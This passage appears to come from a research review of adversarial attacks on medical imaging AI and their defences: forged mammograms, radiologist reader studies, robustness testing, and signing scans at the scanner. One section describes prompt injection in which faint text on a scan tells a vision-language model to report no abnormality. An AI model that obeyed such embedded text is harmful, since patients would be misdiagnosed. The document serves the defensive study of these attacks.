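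This protection exists only if the doctor looks at the scan and forms her own opinion. Finlayson and colleagues report that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first system that could diagnose from images without a clinician's input. Even a doctor who does look may defer to the software on a borderline case, where its opinion is also most useful. The reassurance from Ma and colleagues is a reasonable expectation rather than a result, because the studies described here did not measure how often doctors overrule a model that an attacker has misled.

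Anyone can see an adversarial patch, so it would be a poor way to deceive a radiologist, but it could work on a system that processes images automatically.

### Mammograms with the cancer added or taken away

An attacker can also change what the scan appears to show. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did this with 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a classifier on images from 80% of the women and then made forgeries with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two are trained against each other until the forgeries are convincing. One generator learned to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms, and another to remove it from mammograms of women with cancer.

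The classifier had correctly recognised 44 of 74 cancerous images in the test set. After the generator removed the cancer from those 44, it classified 42 of them as healthy. It had also recognised 319 of 364 healthy images, and it classified 209 of those as cancerous after the generator added a tumour. In total, 251 of 363 forgeries (69.1%) changed a correct answer into a wrong one. Removing cancer may have worked better partly because the classifier already tended to label images as healthy, having missed 30 of the 74 cancerous ones.

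These forgeries exploit a different weakness from PGD. When a forged scan shows a realistic tumour, a classifier that reports cancer has classified the image correctly, even though the patient does not have that tumour. Making the classifier perfectly robust to small perturbations would not help, just as a perfectly robust face recogniser would still accept a printed photograph of the owner. The doctor also loses her advantage over the software, because she sees the same false tumour.

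### What five radiologists caught

Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast imaging specialists to judge whether mammograms were real. The specialists began with 200 real images, but were told only that the first 100 were real. They then judged 436 more, half of them forged. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its forged version and the difference between the two side by side, with no further explanation. Finally they judged 440 new images, half of them forged.

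| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Forgeries caught, before training | Forgeries caught, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, training raised the share of forgeries caught from 46% to 49% but lowered the share of real images accepted from 83% to 78%, which is hardly an improvement. Only Reader 3 clearly got better, catching 16 percentage points more of the forgeries while accepting almost as many real images. Reader 2 caught more forgeries mainly by judging more images to be fake, and ended up accepting only half of the real ones. After training, Reader 5 was more likely to doubt a real mammogram than a forged one. Long experience did not seem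 to help much either, since the best of the five had seven years' experience and the most experienced reader caught the fewest forgeries before training.

This course consisted only of looking at pictures. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this was not the best way to teach the skill, so a better course might have more effect.

In a hospital, far fewer than half of mammograms would be forged. Suppose one in 10,000 is forged, and a radiologist does as well as Reader 4 did before training, catching 71% of forgeries and doubting 6% of real images. Out of 10,000 mammograms, she would doubt about 600 real ones and have a 71% chance of catching the one forgery. No clinic could investigate 600 false alarms to find one forgery. Radiologists at work also aren't looking for forgeries.

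Other features of the test made it harder than real practice. The readers saw the images at reduced resolution and without the patient's earlier scans or medical notes, which Zhou and colleagues point out can reveal that an image is false. A doctor would question a scan that showed no tumour a month after a biopsy had found one. More importantly, the readers judged only whether an image was real and made no diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many patients would have been misdiagnosed.

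The study also doesn't show how well an outsider could do this, because Zhou and colleagues trained the generators on mammograms from the same hospital as the classifier's. They think an attacker could use mammograms from elsewhere, which seems plausible given how common mammography is, but they did not test this.

### Models that answer questions about a scan

Unlike CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, recent vision-language models can answer a doctor's questions about a scan in ordinary language. This makes another attack possible, called prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in the material the model processes. For example, the attacker might write in small, faint letters on the scan that the model should report no abnormality.

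A prompt injection attack, which places instructions as text in the image, needs no gradients, surrogate model or training data. It can work because the model receives the doctor's question and the text in the image together and may treat both as instructions. The attacker only has to make the words legible to the model, so a perturbation budget is a poor measure of the danger. A doctor may miss the words if they are faint enough, or because scans often carry printed labels. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) examined this threat in cancer care, and *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examined it in models that advise surgeons.

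An attacker can also leave the scan alone and supply false evidence alongside it. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of whether a model that has correctly answered a yes-or-no question about a radiology image will change its answer to agree with new evidence, such as a fake prescription. In one version, the model gets no warning that the evidence may be false. In the other, the instructions state at the start that all the images and documents are synthetic. According to the title, recognising a forgery is not enough to protect a model from being swayed by it.

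Under the instructions in both versions, the model must answer with a plain "yes" or "no" and may not decline or suggest consulting a doctor. This makes the answers easy to score, but a medical assistant that is allowed to express doubt could behave differently.

Even without an attacker, vision-language models make mistakes that might look like attacks. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of unusual anatomy. All three were less accurate on the unusual images, and none of the nine changes to the prompt's wording closed the gap. The models probably relied on what they had learned about how bodies usually look instead of on the picture. If so, the gap is an effect of scarcity, since there are few images of people with six fingers to learn from. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

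### How much training data did the attacked models have?

Most of these models were trained on far more images than a small clinic could collect. Ma and colleagues used 75,397 eye images, 53,219 chest X-rays and 18,438 skin images for training. Finlayson and colleagues don't state their totals, but the numbers were probably similar because Ma and colleagues followed their data collection method. The malaria models had about 19,300 training images and the mammography classifier about 3,500. The retinal collection used for LatAtk had 3,662 images in all.

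The model with the least data was not always the easiest to fool. Under black-box PGD, the skin classifier built by Finlayson and colleagues kept 37.9% accuracy, while their eye classifier kept 0.01%, although it probably had about four times as many training images. The black-box patch reversed the order, leaving 1.37% on skin and 3.9% on eyes. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, a one-step attack left 29.98% accuracy on skin and 1.15% on eyes. Skin and eye images differ in so many ways that these results are weak evidence about the effect of the number of labels.

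Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the vulnerability of medical scans partly to a shortage of labels. Their own models had plenty of labelled images, split evenly between the two classes, and still fell to 0%.

None of these experiments was designed to isolate the effect of training set size. Bortsova and colleagues came closest with their small training sets, but they changed the attacker's data at the same time. A cleaner test would train the same network on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 scans from one collection and attack all three versions in the same way. The perturbation would have to be very small, because at 1/255 all three might score zero, leaving nothing to compare. Ma and colleagues went down to 0.2/255, which might be small enough.

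### Has anyone attacked a product that hospitals use?

None of the studies described here attacked a commercial medical imaging product. Finlayson and colleagues say that some of their models have the same architecture as systems already in clinical use, and Rodriguez and colleagues name several products with regulatory approval, such as HealthPNX, but both groups attacked their own networks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial products, but they are general-purpose models, and the test with unusual anatomy involved no attack.

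A hospital product could be harder to fool than a research model, because an outsider may be unable to submit images to it or find out which network it uses. It could also be easier to fool if nobody has tested it against an attack. The Gmail experiment settled this kind of question for one malware detector by sending a real file through the real system, with the company's permission. A similar test in medicine would need the manufacturer's permission and scans that don't belong to a patient under treatment.

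## What protects medical imaging models, and what does it cost in accuracy?

In published tests, the best defences keep medical imaging models right on most attacked scans, but usually lower accuracy on ordinary scans by between one and five percentage points. The protection is probably weaker than those tests suggest, because few of them used an attack designed to beat the defence. A hospital can also check that nobody has altered a scan since the scanner made it. This check doesn't lower the model's accuracy and needs no labelled data, but it can't detect anything an attacker did before the scanner captured the image.

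### Two more missed cancers

A defence affects every scan, including those that nobody attacks. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. If adversarial training lowers the model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it finds) from 90% to 88%, the model will miss 12 cancers instead of 10. If it also wrongly flags an extra 1% of the healthy people, the clinic will call back 99 more of them unnecessarily.

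Now suppose that attackers try to hide cancers. On the scans they alter, the undefended model finds no cancers and the defended model finds 60%. If attackers alter a share *q* of the ill patients' scans, the defence costs 2(1 − *q*) cancers among the unaltered scans and saves 60*q* among the altered ones. The two are equal when *q* is 2/62, or about 3.2%. In general, a defence that loses *c* points on ordinary scans and gains *b* points on attacked ones prevents more mistakes than it causes only if

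$$q > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

An attacker would have to alter every ill patient's scan for about four months in every ten years to reach the 3.2% threshold. The threshold is higher if a radiologist also reads the scans, because she would correct a larger share of the mistakes caused by attacks than of the model's ordinary mistakes. The cancers a model misses on ordinary scans tend to be hard to spot, whereas faint noise can hide an obvious tumour from the model but not from the radiologist. Attacks that make healthy people look ill need a separate calculation, which weighs unnecessary surgery against extra false alarms.

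Finlayson and colleagues call this trade-off an ethical conundrum and ask developers to quantify it. None of the defence studies described here estimates how often attacks happen, so a hospital would have to supply its own estimate of that frequency, *q*.

One explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a robust model has to ignore patterns that would help it predict but are so faint that an attacker can easily reverse them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews this explanation alongside a proof that accuracy and robustness must conflict for certain kinds of data. Such patterns are common in biomedical images, according to the title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026).

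### Separate settings for clean and attacked scans

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid the loss by giving one network different settings for clean and attacked images. The settings belong to its batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal *x*:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

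Here μ and σ are the signal's average and spread over a batch of images, and the network learns γ and β during training. Han and colleagues passed each batch through the network twice, once clean and once attacked with PGD. The two passes shared all parameters outside the normalisation layers, where each had its own μ, σ, γ and β. They then adjusted the network to reduce the sum of the two errors.

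Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC of ResNet-50 models trained on two small collections, one of 6,691 image patches from lung CT scans and the other of 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans. It lowered the AUC less for models trained on 191,027 chest X-rays. With separate normalisation, there was no significant difference from an undefended model in AUC, sensitivity or specificity.

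The evidence for that finding is limited, because the main X-ray test used only 202 images and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 tests. If 20 of the 202 patients had a certain condition, each missed patient would change the sensitivity by five percentage points, so a two-point loss could easily go undetected. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one on three conditions, including enlarged hearts.

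The accuracy lost to the defence also seems to depend on the number of labelled cases. When Han and colleagues trained on 1%, 10% and all of the X-rays, the model with separate normalisation improved on most conditions as the data grew. On pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the collection, the defended models stayed less accurate and less stable than the undefended one. The researchers suggest this was because there were too few cases.

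*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) describes a 2019 study of chest X-rays and tissue images in which training set size did not affect the success of PGD attacks. This fits the earlier evidence that scarce labels make a model harder to defend but do not make it easier to fool.

A more basic problem with separate normalisation is that someone has to choose which settings to use for each new scan. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), which proposed the method for everyday photographs, acknowledges that nobody knows whether an image is clean or attacked when the choice is made. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this choice on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. All the networks in the table were trained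 on both clean and attacked images.

| Normalisation settings used in the test | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| The set for attacked images | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| The set for clean images | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

The network is very accurate with the clean settings and fairly robust with the other set, but never both at once. Han and colleagues link the preserved accuracy to the clean settings and the robustness to the other set. A hospital that used the clean settings to avoid missing cancers might therefore have almost no protection. The choice may matter less for Han and colleagues' models, because their attack budget was much smaller, at just over one brightness level. Testing those models under attack with the clean settings would show whether it does.

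### What radiologists thought of the explanations

Han and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training makes a model's reasoning easier to follow. Six radiologists viewed saliency maps, which colour the pixels that most affect the model's error, for 100 images from each collection. They rated how well the maps pointed to the disease, from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous).

| Average rating | X-ray | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
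|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial training, separate normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but even the best maps were only moderately helpful, since on this scale a 2 means a "doubtful" connection and a 3 a definite but partial one. Training on random noise helped the maps less than adversarial training did. One radiologist gave maps from models trained on noise an average of 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the strength of the noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Han and colleagues leave open whether better maps lead to better diagnoses. If they do, every patient would benefit, which could offset some of the accuracy lost by using a defence.

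### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training is hard to apply to a model that is already in use, and it needs labelled scans that many hospitals don't have. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, therefore left the model alone and changed how it processes each scan:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the scan and add random noise to each.
2. Smooth each copy with a simple filter that removes most of the noise.
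3. Classify every copy with the existing model.
4. Report the class with the most votes, or give no answer if the vote is too close.

The idea is that an adversarial image lies in a small region where the model is wrong, but the model classifies most of the surrounding images correctly. Xu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 model on 3,886 chest X-rays in three classes and 10,015 skin images in seven, using a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

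| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, model alone | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-ray, with voting | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Skin, model alone | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Skin, with voting | 69.0% | 64.1% |

The filter is essential, because without it the noise reduced accuracy on unattacked X-rays to 65.4%. Xu and colleagues warn that other ways of cleaning images, such as compression, may erase a lesion that covers only a few pixels, but their own smoothing filter could do the same. They shrank the skin images to 28×28 pixels, so the test gives little evidence about whether the filter preserves fine detail. The vote took 3.8 seconds per X-ray, but using only 100 copies cut this to 0.1 seconds with nearly the same accuracy.

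The results under attack probably overstate the voting system's robustness. It classified 93.2% of X-rays correctly after a seven-step PGD attack, compared with 91.2% of clean ones, and an attack aimed at the whole system should not make it more accurate. The researchers seem to have computed the attacks on the undefended model. If so, they tested the system only against an attacker who doesn't know about the vote.

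MedRDF has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the randomness of the vote. If the system gives an answer, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it differs from the answer an unlimited number of copies would produce. The guarantee doesn't imply that the answer is correct, or that the unaltered scan would have produced the same answer.

### What randomised smoothing proves

Randomised smoothing, the certified vote that researchers have also tried on Windows malware, proves something about the attacker. For images, the noise must follow a bell curve of size σ. Suppose the leading answer wins a share *p*_A of the votes and the runner-up wins *p*_B. Then no change to the image can reverse the result if its total size, measured as a straight-line distance over all the pixels, is below

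$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice the developer estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the proof carries a small, stated chance of error.

The protected distance is short. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise, and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula gives *R* = 0.32. That covers a change of about 80 of the 256 brightness levels if an attacker alters a single pixel, but only about a third of a level per pixel if the attacker alters all 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 grey image equally. The attacks by Finlayson and colleagues changed pixels by several times that amount.

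The proof holds even against attackers who know everything about the model, which no experiment can show. But it guarantees only that the model's prediction stays the same, so a wrong diagnosis can be certified too.

### A question-answering model that resists PGD

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, December 2025) applied adversarial training to a model that answers questions about medical images. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a public vision-language model, on about 71,000 questions covering eight kinds of image. The model learned first from worked answers and then from a reward for good reasoning, and both stages included some attacked inputs. They reported 84.45% accuracy under PGD attack, a gain of 59 points.

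| Model | Clean images | PGD on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, as downloaded | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Fine-tuned on clean images only | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| SafeMed-R1 | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The 59-point gain is relative to the model fine-tuned on clean images. The gain over the public model as downloaded is only 25 points, because ordinary fine-tuning had made the model much easier to fool. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points on average. Accuracy fell by almost seven points on ultrasound images but rose by three on photographs of the retina.

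The attack may have been fairly weak. PGD reduced the three classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues tested to 0%, but here an undefended public model still answered most questions correctly. Pramana and colleagues give the attack budget they used in training but not in the test. They acknowledge that they did not try other families of attack or an adaptive attack on the model's reasoning. Testing with other attacks matters because the CIFAR-10 network with one shared set of normalisation settings scored 49.75% under PGD but 7.03% under AutoAttack. SafeMed-R1's design includes randomised smoothing, but the paper reports no certified accuracy and says that calculating it for large models still takes a lot of computation.

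The screening formula also works for overall accuracy, with *q* as the share of all images that attackers alter. Assuming the published results are accurate, the last column shows the share above which each defence prevents more errors than it causes.

| Defence | Points lost on clean images | Points gained under attack | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRDF, chest X-ray | 3.2 | 89.6 | 3.4% |
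| MedRDF, skin | 5.1 | 64.1 | 7.4% |
| SafeMed-R1 | 2.8 | 59.3 | 4.5% |

If a stronger attack cut SafeMed-R1's gain from 59 points to 10, its break-even share would rise to 22%. These defences therefore make sense for systems likely to be attacked often, such as those that approve insurance claims, but are hard to justify for ordinary screening.

### Detecting attacked scans

A detector avoids most of this loss of accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged and only flags suspicious scans. Its drawback is false alarms, which take up a radiologist's time but need not cause a missed cancer.

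Ma and colleagues found attacked scans easy to spot. According to Ashraf and colleagues, all four detectors they tried were highly accurate, including some that look for unusual patterns in the network's internal features. But Ashraf and colleagues also describe a later attack that disguises those features and evades detection on X-rays and retinal images.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, claim to have solved this problem. Their detector adds faint random noise to a scan and measures how much the model's output changes. The output should barely change for a clean scan, but should shift back towards the original class for an attacked one. They tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, under four attacks including PGD.

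The headline result of 99.8% comes from the best combination of network, dataset and attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages leave out failed attacks and images the model had misclassified before the attack. When the researchers counted all 624 chest X-rays in one test set, detection fell to 86.1%. That figure slightly understates the detector's protection, since an undetected attack does no harm if it fails.

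As with forged mammograms, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. If attackers had altered ten of a clinic's 10,000 scans, only about 3% of the alarms would be for altered scans.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also say that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, because noise destroys the information an attack depends on. They report no attempt to make one, and there are two reasons to doubt the claim. First, they stopped most of their attacks as soon as the model's answer changed, which a real attacker has no reason to do. Stopping there leaves an image only just on the wrong side of the boundary, where a little noise can easily push it back. Second, Finlayson and colleagues list resistance to random noise as a known property of adversarial examples. The detector's designers expect it to do less well against patches.

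Many defences have failed against stronger attacks, so such a claim needs a determined attempt to disprove it, preferably by other researchers. The testers would have to know how the detector works, try to fool it and the classifier together, and account for the random noise when computing the attack. The most useful result would be the share of all attacked scans that get a wrong answer without raising an alarm, at a stated false alarm rate. If every attempt failed, that would show only that an attack is hard to find, since ruling one out would take a proof.

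Another defence is to clean a suspicious scan instead of rejecting it. Ashraf and colleagues trained a network to remove adversarial noise from chest X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia. PGD attacks had cut accuracy by up to 67%, and cleaning restored at most 16%. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that detectors and cleaners give no guarantee of protection when they fail to recognise or remove the perturbation.

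Combining defences may help. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that adversarial training alone cut the success rate of attacks by 58% and made training take 1.8 times as long. It also reports that adding image filtering blocked 72% of attacked inputs and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3%.

### Protecting the scan instead of the model

Most of the attacks in these experiments require somebody to change an image file after the scanner has produced it. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the scanner immediately store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one pixel does. Before the model reads a scan, the hospital computes the hash again and compares the two. This detects changes of any size, including forged tumours and hidden text, however the attacker computed them.

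The hash must be stored where the attacker can't replace it. Alternatively, the scanner can sign the hash, as a camera can sign its frames for face recognition. Anyone who receives the image can then use a public key to check which scanner made it and that nobody has changed it on the way. The clinic's staff must not have access to the scanner's secret key, because they may be the ones committing fraud. Ordinary steps such as compression and cropping also change the hash, so each program that processes the image has to check the old signature and add a new one.

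Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that an independent organisation process the raw images, so that neither the clinic that sends the bill nor the insurer that pays it can alter them. They compare this to US federal rules for handling laboratory samples. To catch someone who submits another person's scan, a system can compare it with the patient's earlier ones, since retinas, X-rays and skin can be as distinctive as fingerprints.

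| Attack | Signature from the scanner | Independent processing | Comparison with earlier scans | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise added to the file | Exposes it | Prevents it if the scanner sends the image directly | No help | May see that the model is wrong |
| Tumour added to or removed from the file | Exposes it | Prevents it if the scanner sends the image directly | May raise suspicion | Often misses it |
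| Another patient's scan | Exposes it only if the signature covers the patient's identity | No help | Can expose it | May notice |
| Patch on the camera lens | No help | No help | No help | Can see the patch |

A patch on the camera lens defeats both signatures and independent processing, because the patch is already in the image when the camera records it. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an eye doctor who attaches one so that an outside company's model reports disease in every patient. A person who looked at the images would notice the patch, so human review is most useful here, where the technical checks fail.

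None of these measures needs labelled scans or lowers the model's accuracy, so they especially suit hospitals with little data. The obstacles are money and coordination. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, five companies supplied about half the market for electronic health records in the United States, and hundreds of others supplied the rest. They had no shared way to check that a message was authentic and unaltered, so a signature added by one program would be of little use if the next couldn't read it.

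Hospitals also replace shared systems very slowly. In 2013, most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with codes published in 1978, although a replacement had come out in 1990. Finlayson and colleagues cite estimates that switching would cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years. Image archives have similar problems. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite figures that more than 90% of healthcare institutions use digital archives, many of which lack modern security features.

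Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals seriously consider such protection for any medical model that someone has a financial reason to attack. A hospital could start with the few scanners whose images help decide payments, and add the rest of its network once suppliers agree on a common standard.

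## How can robustness be tested when test cases are scarce too?

A few test cases can be enough to show that a defence is bad, but not that it is very good. If a defended model withstands attacks on all 50 scans in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. More scans would lower that figure, but only for the attacks tried, and many defences have failed as soon as somebody tried a better attack. US and EU authorities now name adversarial examples as a risk, but they don't specify how many attacked cases a model must withstand.

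### Fifty scans without a failure

Suppose a hospital attacks 50 scans and the defended model classifies all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate were 6%, it would pass 50 times in a row with a probability of 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. A true rate of 3% would give the same perfect score about 22% of the time, so the test can hardly rule it out. Statisticians often report the highest failure rate that would still give such a good result at least 5% of the time. For *n* test cases without a failure, this 95% upper bound is

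$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Attacked scans | Upper bound, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Showing that a model is vulnerable takes far fewer test cases than showing that it is robust. If an attack fools a model on ten scans out of ten, the true failure rate is at least 74% at the same level of confidence.

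The formula assumes independent cases, so the relevant sample size is the number of patients rather than images. If 30 patients supply ten slices each, and results for slices from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 slices are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. This raises the bound from 1% to above 5%. The same problem affects video frames of a few volunteers and variants of a single malware family.

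Small losses of ordinary accuracy are even harder to measure. In the earlier screening example, a defence lowered the share of cancers found from 90% to 88%. A tester would need about 3,800 cancers for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both models read the same scans and disagreed on 4% of the cancers, about 780 would be enough. That is still nearly eight times as many as the clinic had among its 10,000 patients.

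Labelled cases kept for testing also can't be used for training. A hospital that sets aside 300 of its 800 annotated scans loses more than a third of its training data. It could instead train several models and test each on the scans left out of its training, so that every scan is used for testing once. But this tests the training method rather than the model the hospital will use. And if the developer adjusts the defence after seeing which scans it failed on, those scans no longer provide an independent test.

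Certified robustness doesn't remove the limit either. A certificate covers one particular scan, so even if all 50 test scans are certified, almost 6% of future scans could still be impossible to certify.

### Ten thousand pictures and the wrong attack

A large test set measures precisely how well a model withstands the attack used in the test, but that attack may be much weaker than the best one available. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows this with thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel's brightness with a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether it is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. Combined with adversarial training, the defence seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then cut accuracy to 30%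 with a better one. With 10,000 test images, the statistical margin of error on the 80% was less than one percentage point, but the figure overstated the model's robustness by at least 50 points.

The original attack failed because the defence had hidden the gradient. Under thermometer encoding, raising a pixel from 0.62 to 0.66 changes none of the entries, so the gradient is zero and an attack such as PGD has no direction to follow. Raising the same pixel to 0.71 does change an entry and may change the model's output. The model is therefore as easy to fool as before, but the gradient can't be used to find the changes that fool it.

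Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can hide gradients, and a principle for getting around each:

- **Steps with no useful slope**, as in thermometer encoding. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but calculates the gradient from a smooth approximation of it.
- **Randomness**, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.
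- **Very long calculations**, which can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control. The attacker searches only among inputs that the long calculation would leave unchanged, or again uses an approximation.

They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table gives four examples.

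| Defence | Accuracy under the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and their developers had made more modest claims. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that ε. Adversarial training alone did better than adversarial training with thermometer encoding added. The combined model's developers had trained it against their own weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

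The designers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, which is a good reason to distrust the similar claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the noise-based detector for medical scans. Another detector in the 2018 study failed even when the attacker didn't know it existed, because the attack pushed images well past the decision boundary instead of just beyond it.

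### Five warning signs

Some results suggest that an attack is failing to find a model's weak points:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the changes fails on some inputs.
4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
5. A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

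Each of these is nearly impossible if the attack works properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker who may change every pixel freely can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

The signs can reveal a bad test, but a test that shows none of them isn't necessarily good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as sufficient. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and warned that the five signs don't catch every case of hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own list.

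The problem persists. In 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi defeated Android malware detectors that had looked robust partly because earlier attacks rounded their changes badly.

### What an adaptive test requires

In an adaptive test, the developer finalises every detail of the defence before the tester designs an attack on it. The tester knows how the defence works and may do anything the stated threat model allows. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the test starts again.

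The attack has to target the whole system, including any filter, vote or detector, and average over any randomness. Athalye and colleagues say that a realistic threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can submit inputs. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust. A sensible tester therefore keeps adding steps and restarts until the attack's success rate stops rising. An attacker that learns by trial and error, such as REPLICANT, has to be retrained against the defence, or the defence will look stronger than it is.

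Like AutoAttack, the test should combine several kinds of attack and count a case as a pass only if the model survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 scans out of 100 and another fools it on 30 different ones. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but a real attacker can pick whichever works, so the correct figure is 40%. In symbols, if *f*(*a*(*x*)) is 1 when the model is right about input *x* after attack *a* and 0 otherwise, then

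$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\, f(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, f(a(x)).$$

The tester should report the left-hand side. All of this takes skill and computing time but no extra patients, so testers should use strong attacks even when scans are scarce.

### What to vary

A single success rate describes one attacker, one budget and one set of cases. A credible test in these fields would vary at least six things:

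| | Face recognition | Malware | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Parameters, similarity scores, or only "match" and "no match" | Parameters, or only the verdict | Parameters, the public backbone, or neither |
| Surrogate's training data | Same face collection or another | Same apps or others | Same hospital or another |
| Budget | Size of the patch, number of attempts | Number and kind of changes, including unfamiliar code | From below one brightness level to clearly visible |
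| Visibility to experts | A guard at the gate | An analyst inspecting the program | A radiologist reading the scan |
| Subgroup | Age, sex, skin tone | Malware family | Disease, patient group, scanner |
| Date of the data | New kinds of artefact | Months since training | New machines and patients |

A tester can attack the same 50 scans in hundreds of ways by varying the attacker's knowledge, the surrogate and the budget. Testing across subgroups and dates requires new cases, so a developer should use scarce labels for that. Dividing 300 scans equally among six scanners leaves 50 for each, which raises the upper bound for any one scanner back to almost 6%.

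One surrogate is probably too few to test robustness. Curl and colleagues found that attacks built on several surrogates succeeded in 92.3% of black-box tests, compared with about 81% for attacks built on one. Their networks had no medical fine-tuning, so the exact figures mean little, but attackers also did better with more surrogates in the Gmail experiment.

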